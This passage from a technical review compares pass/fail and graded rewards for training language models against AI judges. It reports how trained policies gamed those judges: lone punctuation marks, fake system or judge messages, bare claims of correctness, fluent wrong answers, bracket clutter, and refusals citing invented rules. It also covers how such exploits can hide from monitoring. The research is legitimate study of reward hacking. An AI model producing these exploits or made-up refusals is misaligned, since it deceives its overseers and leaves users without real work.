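Earlier research had shown that such judges pass some absurd answers, and Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 kinds. These include a lone punctuation mark, random characters, a phrase that introduces reasoning but gives none, a bare claim to be correct, and text written to look like an instruction to the grader. The researchers measured how often each of seven judges passed a typical example of each kind on 471 problems.

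Accuracy on ordinary answers gave judges little protection against exploitation. One judge was 97.9% accurate on a balanced set of the policy's right and wrong answers, yet it passed an answer consisting of a single punctuation mark on 63% of the problems. The largest judge, with 35 billion parameters, passed the same mark on 85% of them, though it rejected almost all the other patterns on the list. The smallest, a half-billion-parameter model built for checking answers, passed each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems.

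A false-positive rate describes only the judge, and a policy can't exploit a pattern that it never writes. The researchers therefore combined both conditions in a quantity they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in these runs), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples of the pattern per step at the start of training.

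The original policy hardly ever wrote such answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the 14 patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, varying the mix so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the set for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. They recorded the exposures before reinforcement learning began.

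They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each. In 24 runs, they combined four judges with two difficulty levels and three starting policies. Nine more runs tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three used policies without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited if wrong answers that showed it and still passed rose by at least five percentage points as a share of all test answers, and the increase held at the next check.

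Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy produced it at the start. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest starting frequency in two, with one run in both groups. In the other five runs, it had neither.

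### Frequency against false positives

Lyu and colleagues tested this more directly in six further runs. They planted only two patterns in each starting policy, choosing them so that one was more frequent and the other had the higher false-positive rate. Together the two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, compared with about a quarter for the 14 patterns in the main runs. The table shows one run of each type.

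| Planted pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share of problems on which it passes | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | yes, at step 60 |
| Claim to be correct with a vague appeal to theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| Lone punctuation mark | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | yes, at step 40 |
| Reasoning opener with nothing after it | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
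| Claim to be correct with a vague appeal to theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | yes, at step 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six runs. Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, this was at a step number of about 280 divided by the exposure, which suggests that exploitation begins after a pattern has been rewarded a roughly fixed number of times. In the six later runs, it began earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

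The order could change later in training. In the run with the punctuation mark, the policy began to exploit the empty reasoning opener only ten steps afterwards, and by step 300 the opener had replaced the mark. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the comparison within each group. Once most answers in a group are punctuation marks, the average pass rate is close to 69%, so an opener that passes on 86% of problems scores above the average. The reward had only two values, but the policy still moved from one worthless answer to another that passed more often, as critics of pass/fail rewards predict.

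Blocking a known exploit didn't help much either. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited in the original run. The rule delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and the policies exploited other patterns instead.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The policy exploited the judge in none of the runs on easy problems, which the starting model had solved five to seven times. In the early steps, the four main judges were equally strict on both, passing 14.7% of the planted patterns at each level of difficulty.

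Lyu and colleagues point to the size of the reward under GRPO. The judges that could be fooled passed about 21% of all answers on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones. The formula for binary advantages therefore gives a pass an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The number of failures matters as well. A pattern gains probability only if it passes more often than the policy's other answers. If $q_0$ is the pass rate of the starting policy, the average advantage of a pattern is roughly

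$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

A pattern that passes on 61% of problems has an average advantage of about $(0.61-0.21)/0.41 = +0.98$ on hard prompts, where the mean pass rate is 21%. On easy prompts, where the mean is 64%, its advantage is $(0.61-0.64)/0.48 = -0.06$, so training slightly discourages the pattern even though the judge passes it just as often. The formula is consistent with a run in which the judge passed 26% of ordinary answers and a fake system message had a false-positive rate of 30%, only slightly higher. The policy never took up the fake message, although it had the highest exposure of the patterns still allowed.

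Without GRPO's division, these averages would keep their signs, but the hard-prompt average would fall to +0.40 and the easy-prompt average would be just below zero. The danger is therefore greatest where a policy mostly fails, which is also where supporters of fine grades say a policy learns too little from pass/fail rewards. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so the difference between them may not be due to difficulty alone.

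### How much depends on planting

The main limitation of these results is that the patterns were planted. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had passed all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that a policy exploited first. Consistent with this, the three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

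An unseeded policy could still start exploiting the judge in a longer run. Extrapolating the timing rule to an exposure of 0.03 puts the first exploit at about 10,000 steps, although this is far outside the range of the data and the true number could be very different. The experiment shows which of several available exploits a policy will take up first, but it provides little evidence about how often real policies start out with any of them.

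The policy was also small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might find other kinds of exploits. The detectors covered only the 14 known patterns and excluded any answer with real mathematical work in it. They would have missed a policy that raised its score by writing more confident solutions, though that is harder when the judge has the correct answer.

### Fluent solutions with wrong answers

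Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, removed the correct answer from the judge's prompt and used a continuous reward. The judge read a school arithmetic problem from GSM8K and a proposed solution, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the calibrated probability of "Yes":

$$r = \sigma(aG + b), \qquad G = \operatorname{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{No})$$

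Logits are the scores a language model gives each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. Wang fitted the constants $a$ and $b$ to each judge, then trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against various judges using GRPO without a KL penalty, for 12 combinations in all.

To count false positives, Wang also set a cutoff for each combination at the score that 80% of correct answers exceeded before training. The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is measured on 200 held-out problems, with the policy always choosing its most likely next token. Acceptance is the share of those answers that the training judge passed. The false-positive rates come from training answers.

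| Judge | Policy | Judge's discriminative ability | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Acceptance, start → step 150 | False-positive rate, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 74.0% | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 84.4% | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 88.5% | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 84.2% | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
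| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 82.9% | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 87.3% | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

The 3B Qwen judge's acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage of training.

A policy might fail to improve because the training recipe is too short or too weak. Wang checked this by repeating the recipe with the gold label as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from zero, so its flat accuracy under a judge is not in itself a sign of hacking. Drops in its accuracy are stronger evidence, because at step 150 it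 was still 32% accurate with gold rewards, compared with 25% under the 3B judge and 9% under the 1.5B judge.

Wang found that the answers that fooled the judges were confident, ordinary-looking solutions with a slip in the arithmetic or a wrong set-up. They contained no strange symbols or trigger phrases. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge scored the solution 0.82.

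The problem would have been easy to miss from the training answers alone. With the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B policy's sampled answers rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. A check at step 50 showed that accuracy had risen because the policy was giving its most likely answer more consistently, even though that answer was right no more often than before. Gold rewards produced the same early rise.

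### Better judges and deeper hacking

Wang measures the depth of hacking by how far the false-positive rate rises towards 100%:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

With the 0.5B policy, $h$ averaged 0.82 over steps 101 to 150 under the 3B judge and 0.37 under the 7B judge. Across the 12 combinations of judge and policy, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's discriminative ability before training. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14 and is probably too narrow, since several combinations share a judge or a policy. The judge's size predicted depth less reliably. Within each family of models the larger judge was harder to fool, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, $h$ ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

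This seems to contradict the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, who tested how well different measures ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones. Exposure ranked 97.4% of such pairs correctly and the false-positive rate 93.7%, but the judge's general accuracy ranked only 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing. A likely explanation is that an accuracy test catches only the kinds of mistakes in its sample. Wang's policies exploited ordinary-looking wrong answers, which were common in the test of discriminative ability. But a balanced sample of sincere attempts contains no lone punctuation marks, so accuracy on that sample doesn't show whether the judge would reward them.

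### A judge with five grades

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, using a judge that graded correctness from 1 to 5. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw the problem, the policy's reasoning and response, and the true answer. The table gives the policies' accuracy on test questions after training.

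| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without any restraint, the larger policy lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems, falling to 1.9% accuracy. The judge's score rose sharply as the policies filled their answers with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answer. The smaller policy finished above its starting accuracy, perhaps because it started so low, but it reached less than half the accuracy that a simple rule produced. Ackermann and colleagues trained the small policy three times per condition and report a single figure for the large one, so the large policy's result may be unusually bad.

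Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the policy gradient. The theory is that hacks tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot, and that the penalty steers training towards flatter regions where the judge is more reliable. If so, merging adjacent grades would do little against such a hack, because the clutter lifts a wrong answer by several grades at once. However, the paper's proof assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it doesn't rule out flat hacks. The experiment used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't magnify small differences in score, so such magnification can't explain the collapse.

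### Averaged verdicts

These failures are easy to dismiss because the policies and judges were small. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger models at Google DeepMind. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't see the correct answer. The problems resembled those of a competition for talented school students.

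The study is mainly about debate, in which a second player criticizes each solution before the judge decides. Its baseline is plain training on the judge's verdicts. For each solution, the researchers sampled the verdict eight times and used the share of passes as the reward. This gives nine possible values, so a phrase that wins one extra pass earns a slightly higher reward.

In the baseline, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and then declined while the reward kept rising. Agreement between the judge's verdicts and correctness also fell steadily. The policy learned to insert fake judge comments, write in an authoritative tone, take mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. The fake comments appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written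 assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, the policy learned to hack it faster. Hacking also got worse when the judge had to choose between two solutions instead of judging one. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept the verdicts reliable for much longer, but only when critiques had a word limit. Without one, the critic learned to win by writing at length. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to hack it. They suspect that a policy trained strongly enough will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward.

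Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found much the same on general instructions, which have no single correct answer. Their judges graded from 0 to 9, and the reward was continuous because it averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. The gold score came from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, whose grades were also used to train the judges. All the policies trained against judges without a reasoning step ended up severely hacking the reward, and most reached its maximum of 9. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

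A scale from 0 to 9 caps the reward at 9. These policies' rewards rose to 9 and stayed there while the gold score fell, so a cap gives no protection if bad answers can reach it.

A policy can exploit a judge even when the judge reasons before grading and the gold score rises along with the reward. Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 answers from one policy trained with such a judge. In all of them, the policy refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, and GPT-4.1 preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. A gold score from another language model can evidently fail in the same way as the judge it is supposed to check.

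### Would a coarser score have helped?

| Study | Possible rewards | Does the judge see the correct answer? | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 2 | yes | empty or meaningless answers |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 5 | yes | answers cluttered with brackets and tags |
| Kenton and colleagues | 9 | no | solutions with comments posing as the judge's |
| Wang | continuous, 0 to 1 | no | fluent solutions with wrong results |
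| Liu and colleagues (reasoning judges) | continuous, 0 to 9 | no such answer exists | refusals that cite invented rules |

Policies hacked rewards with two values, five values and a continuous range. But the studies also differ in their policies, judges, tasks and algorithms, and none trained the same policy against the same judge on two different scales, so they can't show whether coarse rewards make hacking rarer or slower. The form of the hack seems to depend on whether the judge has the correct answer, though five studies are too few to be sure. Policies fooled judges without the correct answer by writing answers that looked or sounded right. When the judge had it, they used clutter and empty text instead, which is plausible because a fluent solution with the wrong number fails a simple comparison.

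In four of the five studies, the gold score measures only whether the final answer is correct, so it can't detect a policy that starts to flatter the reader while still getting the answer right. The small stylistic exploits that coarse grades are meant to remove could therefore have been spreading in any of these runs.

Coarse grades might still help against worthless answers by making them harder to reach. A continuous score can lead a policy from a hesitant wrong solution to a slightly more confident one and then to one that the judge wrongly passes, with a small reward for each step. A pass/fail reward gives nothing until an answer passes. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, fine-tuning had already put the exploits within the policy's reach, so it did not need those intermediate rewards. Without the fine-tuning, it found none of the exploits in 300 steps. Wang's policies needed no planted examples,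 but between 16% and 56% of their wrong answers already passed at the start, depending on the judge and the policy. Training them on the pass/fail verdict at Wang's cutoff, with everything else unchanged, would show whether the false-positive rate under the 3B judge still rises from 27% to 86%.

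## How many grades, and where to put the cut

A pass/fail reward at Wang's cutoff would fail one correct answer in five. Two independent correct answers would then get different verdicts with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A lower cutoff would give different verdicts to fewer pairs of correct answers but would pass more wrong answers.

A developer who chooses a pass/fail reward still has to decide where to put the cut and whether to use the judge's most likely verdict, a sampled verdict or the probability the judge assigns to a pass. The same decisions come up with three grades or ten.

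### Cutting through a class of equals

Viswanathan and colleagues calculate the cost of a misplaced cut. As in their main argument, they assume that the scores of equally good answers spread evenly over a range of width $s$, here centred on $c$. If the cut $t$ lies inside this range, a share $q = \tfrac12 - (t-c)/s$ of the answers passes. Two of them get different verdicts when one passes and the other fails, which has probability $2q(1-q)$. Substituting for $q$ gives

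$$P(\text{separated}) = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - 2\left(\frac{t-c}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

The maximum covers cuts outside the range, where all the answers fall on the same side. Suppose good answers score between 7 and 9, so $c = 8$ and $s = 2$:

| Cut | Good answers that pass | Pairs of good answers separated | Groups of eight good answers with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
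| 7.2 | 90% | 18% | 57% |
| 7.5 | 75% | 37.5% | 90% |
| 8.0 | 50% | 50% | 99% |

A cut at 7.2 fails only a tenth of good answers, but 57% of all-good groups still contain both passes and fails. In about two-thirds of those groups a single answer fails, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65. Because GRPO rescales every mixed group to the same spread, the cut at 7.2 leaves the false signal at full strength in these groups and removes it only from the other 43%. A cut at 8.0 leaves about as much false signal in all-good groups as the raw score does.

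More grades mean more cuts, and each of them can run through a class of equals. Suppose the developer doesn't know where the classes lie and spaces the cuts evenly, so that their alignment with the classes is a matter of chance. The same error model then gives:

| Width of a grade | Equal answers that get different grades | Answers one class apart that get different grades |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quality class | 58% | 96% |
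| One class | 33% | 83% |
| Two classes | 17% | 50% |
| One class, cuts exactly between classes | 0% | 100% |

Wider grades give different scores to fewer equally good answers, but they also give the same score to more answers of unequal quality. Only placing the cuts better reduces both kinds of error, and that requires some knowledge of where quality changes. A cut can also be in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to these classes, as with Chen and colleagues' lenient VeriScore cut at 0.5.

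A cut at the group median adapts to each prompt without tuning, but it separates answers that are equally good. If eight equally good answers have eight different scores, four pass and four fail, which separates 16 of the 28 pairs, or 57%. That is worse than a fixed cut through the centre of the class. A median cut can also fail a good answer in a mixed group. In the first group of the opening example, the median is 8.15, so the good answer that scored 8.1 fails along with the three bad ones and gets an advantage of −1, compared with +0.77 under the fixed cut at 6.

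On the tied answers in RewardBench 2, the raw scores from the four reward models placed every correct answer above every wrong one for 69% to 99% of prompts. The median cut did so for only 2.9% of prompts with each model, because it can separate the answers this way only when half of them are correct.

This complicates the reward-variance argument for placing the cut where half the answers pass. Once nearly all of a policy's answers are good, that cut separates good answers from other good answers. Clustering avoids this by looking for gaps between scores, so it can give every answer in an all-good group the same grade.

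### Reading a score off a yes/no judge

A judge that answers only "Yes" or "No" can still supply a fine-grained reward, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word before it writes one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula. With $q(v)$ for the probability of word $v$ at the position of the verdict,

$$p(\text{Yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{Yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{Yes}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in \text{No}} q(v)}$$

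Each sum adds the probabilities of the different spellings of one verdict. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54, "yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 goes to irrelevant words, then $p(\text{Yes}) = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75$.

The developer can use this number as the reward, take the more likely verdict, sample one verdict from it, or average several sampled verdicts. Averaging eight verdicts, as in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, gives nine possible rewards. The table shows how each method would rank two answers with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.70.

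| Reward | Answer with 0.75 ahead | Tied | Answer with 0.70 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely verdict | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One sampled verdict | 22.5% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Average of eight verdicts | 48% | 22% | 31% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging verdicts recovers fine differences slowly. A gap of 0.05 would need about 640 verdicts per answer to be twice as large as its standard error. Reading the probability directly takes one call, but the developer needs access to the judge's word probabilities, and a commercial service may reveal them for only the 20 most likely words.

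The soft reward that Su and colleagues define can give the same answer different scores depending on which verdict the verifier samples. The reward is the probability of "1" if the sampled verdict is 1, and one minus the probability of "0" if it is 0. Suppose the verifier gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "0" a probability of 0.20. The answer would then earn 0.60 when the verdict is a pass and 0.80 when it is a fail. The two rewards are equal only if the verifier puts all its probability on "0" and "1", which is probably nearly true of a model told to write nothing else. Dividing the probability of "1" by the sum of the two probabilities, as in the formula above, avoids the problem.

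### From yes/no labels to an unbounded score

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an Nvidia method that combines binary labels with a continuous reward. They started with written human feedback on about 41,000 pairs of answers. A language model extracted principles from the feedback, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", and recorded whether the answer fulfilled each one. The researchers then trained reward models to answer "Yes" or "No" given a prompt, an answer and a principle.

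They chose binary labels because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, and the disagreement gets worse for a narrow principle such as concision. They also dropped the 13.8% of principles labelled "partially" fulfilled, since "partially" might mean 10% or 90%.

The reward, however, is

$$r = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

This is the log-odds of "Yes", which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% gives 0, 75% gives 1.1, 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9% gives 6.9. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the reward as much as moving from 50% to 91%. Log-odds keep the kind of gain that the log-sigmoid and PAR damp, so a yes/no judge read this way has none of the protection of a pass/fail reward.

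Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on this reward, and the model's score on the second version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. They didn't train a second policy on the plain verdicts, so we don't know how much the fine differences contributed.

A probability of "Yes" also measures the reward model's confidence, whereas a grade measures how much of the principle an answer fulfils. Since the training data contained no partly fulfilled principles, a probability of 0.5 means that the reward model can't tell whether the answer fulfils the principle. An answer that clearly does half of what the principle asks might get the same 0.5, or it might get 0.1. A policy trained on this probability is rewarded for making its answers look more certain to pass, whether or not they do more of the task.

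### Reward models trained on ordered grades

Several reward models from 2026 learn from ordered grades, but most of them don't give coarse rewards. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions to a model's answers into four ordered categories, from complaints about errors to positive engagement. Its training method uses the order of the categories without assuming equal distances between them, and the trained reward model outputs a continuous score.

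*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the digits 1 to 9 as grades. The reward model gives each digit a probability, and training raises the probability that the preferred answer in a pair gets the higher grade. The final score is an average weighted by these probabilities:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\, p(k)$$

An answer with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 averages 7.4, while one with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6 averages 6.6. Taking only the most likely grade would give both a 7. In the paper's tests, using only the most likely grade reduced performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced so many ties.

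That loss is weaker evidence for fine scores than it looks. These tests count every tie as a failure, so Viswanathan and colleagues' objection to standard benchmarks applies to them too. They make a similar point about *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains a reward model on labels that record how strongly people prefer one answer over another. That paper aims for higher overall accuracy and does not measure oversensitivity separately.

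### How consistently judges use different scales

More grades help only if the judge can use them consistently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, keeping the rest of the training setup the same. They trained two small Qwen policies with each of two judges, which assessed medical and scientific answers against several criteria, and tested the policies on four sets of questions.

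Ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They did so in seven of eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, but in only three of eight with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The gains with the stronger judge were small, averaging 1.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and several were smaller than the variation between runs. The model that graded the final answers, gpt-oss-120b, belongs to the same family as the stronger judge, so some of the gain could come from the two models favoring similar answers.

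The ratings were no more accurate than true/false verdicts. With gpt-oss-20b, they agreed less often with the majority view of three larger models. Ratings did produce fewer ties, and five repeated calls to the judge agreed more closely in seven of eight settings. However, Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their measure of agreement for ratings, so the comparison may not be exact. A judge can also be consistently biased. The better training results therefore fit the argument that a policy needs differences in score to learn from, even when individual judgements are slightly less accurate.

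*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Six language models and twelve graduate students scored 150 items on all three scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores match exactly.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models, all items | Agreement on MT-Bench only |
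|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and the 0–10 scale did worst, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench's open-ended questions. The type of task mattered much more than the scale. When the same model scored the same items on all three scales, its scores agreed almost perfectly on judgements of similarity or toxicity. On MT-Bench, agreement averaged 0.74 and was only 0.48 for the weakest model.

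These results are weaker evidence about coarseness than they seem, because raters could use fractions on every scale. A score of 3.7 out of 5 is as fine as 74 out of 100, so the experiment varied the scale's range, not its number of grades. The intraclass correlation also penalizes a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, whereas GRPO removes that offset by subtracting the group mean. No experiment appears to have compared 2, 5, 10 and 100 fixed grades with the same judge and answers.

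### What a third grade can reveal

A different argument for more grades concerns the people who monitor training. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each pass/fail verdict as a hidden score $S$ compared with a cut $\tau$. Suppose training stretches the scores around the cut:

$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau), \qquad d > 0$$

Each score stays on the same side of the cut, so the verdicts stay the same, and anyone who sees only the verdicts will miss the change in scores.

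For a single criterion whose scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the pass rate at a cut $\tau$ is $\Phi\big((\mu-\tau)/\sigma\big)$. The pass rate therefore determines the ratio of $\mu - \tau$ to $\sigma$, but not either number separately. In the following example, the cut is at 6, and policy B's scores are policy A's stretched by a factor of 2. A second boundary at 5 creates a middle grade.

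| Policy | Mean and standard deviation | Pass (above 6) | Partial (5 to 6) | Fail (below 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 1 | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| B | 8 and 2 | 84.1% | 9.2% | 6.7% |

Both policies have the same pass rate, but B writes nearly three times as many very poor answers. The second boundary adds a second equation, and together the two determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Cole proves a general version for several criteria. If the hidden scores are jointly normal and the boundaries stay fixed, the scores on a criterion can be stretched without changing the grade frequencies exactly when that criterion has only two grades. A fourth grade rules out no further stretches and adds another boundary that has to stay fixed.

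To test this, Cole used answers from Qwen3-4B policies trained with GRPO. A larger Qwen model graded each answer on seven criteria, marking each criterion as fully, partly or not met. For each criterion on two sets of problems, MATH and SciBench, he constructed a stretch by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches could be detected from pass/fail verdicts, as the theorem guarantees. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These detection rates are upper limits, because the test was given the exact distributions before and after the stretch, while a real monitor would have to estimate them.

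The model behind the analysis fitted less well. It describes ordinary improvement as a change in one shared factor that affects all criteria. It predicted the shifts in grades better than assuming no change on MATH and SciBench, but worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, perhaps because answers there improve on some criteria and not others. HealthBench is also the closest of the three to the open-ended tasks for which developers most need a judge. Even on MATH and SciBench, the boundaries between grades drifted during training, although the theorem requires them to stay fixed.

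Cole acknowledges that the invisible changes were constructed. Ten runs that deliberately rewarded presentation over soundness all left traces that ordinary improvement couldn't explain, and four searches through real answers found no perfectly hidden exploit. The blind spot exists mathematically, but we don't know how often training enters it.

### What to reward and what to record

Cole recommends keeping three grades and rewarding them with 0, 0.5 and 1. His theorem supports recording the middle grade, but it doesn't show that the policy should earn half a point for it. Under a pass/fail reward, a change to an answer that doesn't alter its verdict earns nothing, which is what supporters of coarse rewards want. Giving half a point for the middle grade would reward some of these changes. It would also add a second cut, which can give equally good answers different rewards, and it could keep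 the policy stuck at half-right answers, as in Shang and colleagues' experiments.

Giving half a point for a partly correct answer can provide a training signal in a group where no answer passes. How much this helps depends on the task and the policy's current pass rate. Finer scores also help with monitoring, but this doesn't require changing the reward. A developer can train on the judge's more likely verdict and record the probability of "Yes" from the same judge call. The recorded probabilities will then show if passing answers drift towards the cut while the pass rate stays at 84%.

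Finer records can't reveal every exploit. A confident tone, for example, could raise the score on each criterion in the same proportions as a real gain in ability would. Cole constructed two such cases whose grades matched in all 2,187 possible combinations, although the implied accuracy of the answers differed by 18 percentage points. Even continuous scores would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require a gold score.

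## What happens when many yes/no items are added up

A yes/no judge can produce a fine-grained score even without its word probabilities if it answers many questions about the same text. For a medical question, it might check whether the answer names a likely cause, mentions side effects and says when to see a doctor. Developers call this set of checks a checklist or a *rubric*, and the reward is usually the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies.

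Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used these lists to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote a separate list for each instruction and reported their results in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. Such lists appeal partly because a developer can see which items earned the reward, whereas a reward model gives a score, such as 8.3, without explanation.

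A policy can learn from summed checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes four Qwen3-4B policies trained this way, one each for medicine, science, writing and dialogue. Their average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6, but four of those benchmarks also score answers against lists of criteria. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%.

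### Coarse verdicts, fine total

If $s_i$ is 1 when the judge finds item $i$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the item's weight, the usual reward for a list of $m$ items is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i}$$

A reward that adds up $m$ equally weighted yes/no items has $m+1$ levels. With unequal weights it can have up to $2^m$, because every combination of verdicts may give a different total. For example, weights of 1, 2 and 4 produce all eight totals from 0 to 7. The medical checklists used for training in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) have about 30 items on average. A checklist of that length allows 31 levels with equal weights and up to about a billion with unequal ones.

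Adding up the verdicts breaks most of the ties that a single pass/fail verdict creates. This helps when every answer in a group is poor, because some will satisfy more items than others. When every answer is good, however, the judge's errors can again separate equally good answers. Suppose eight answers all deserve full marks and the judge wrongly fails 2% of items at random. With a single item, 85% of such groups remain tied. With ten items, the judge gives 80 verdicts per group, and only about 20% of groups have no errors. If one answer loses one item by mistake, GRPO penalizes it as heavily as if it had failed every item.

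### Making up for a missed essential item

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the judge scores the answer on ten equally weighted yes/no items. The essential item requires the answer to say that a baby under three months old with a fever needs medical help at once. The other nine cover things like fluids, light clothing and how to take a temperature. The pass rates below are invented.

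| Items | Pass rate | Share of the maximum score | Share of the variance in scores | Groups of eight with mixed verdicts on an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
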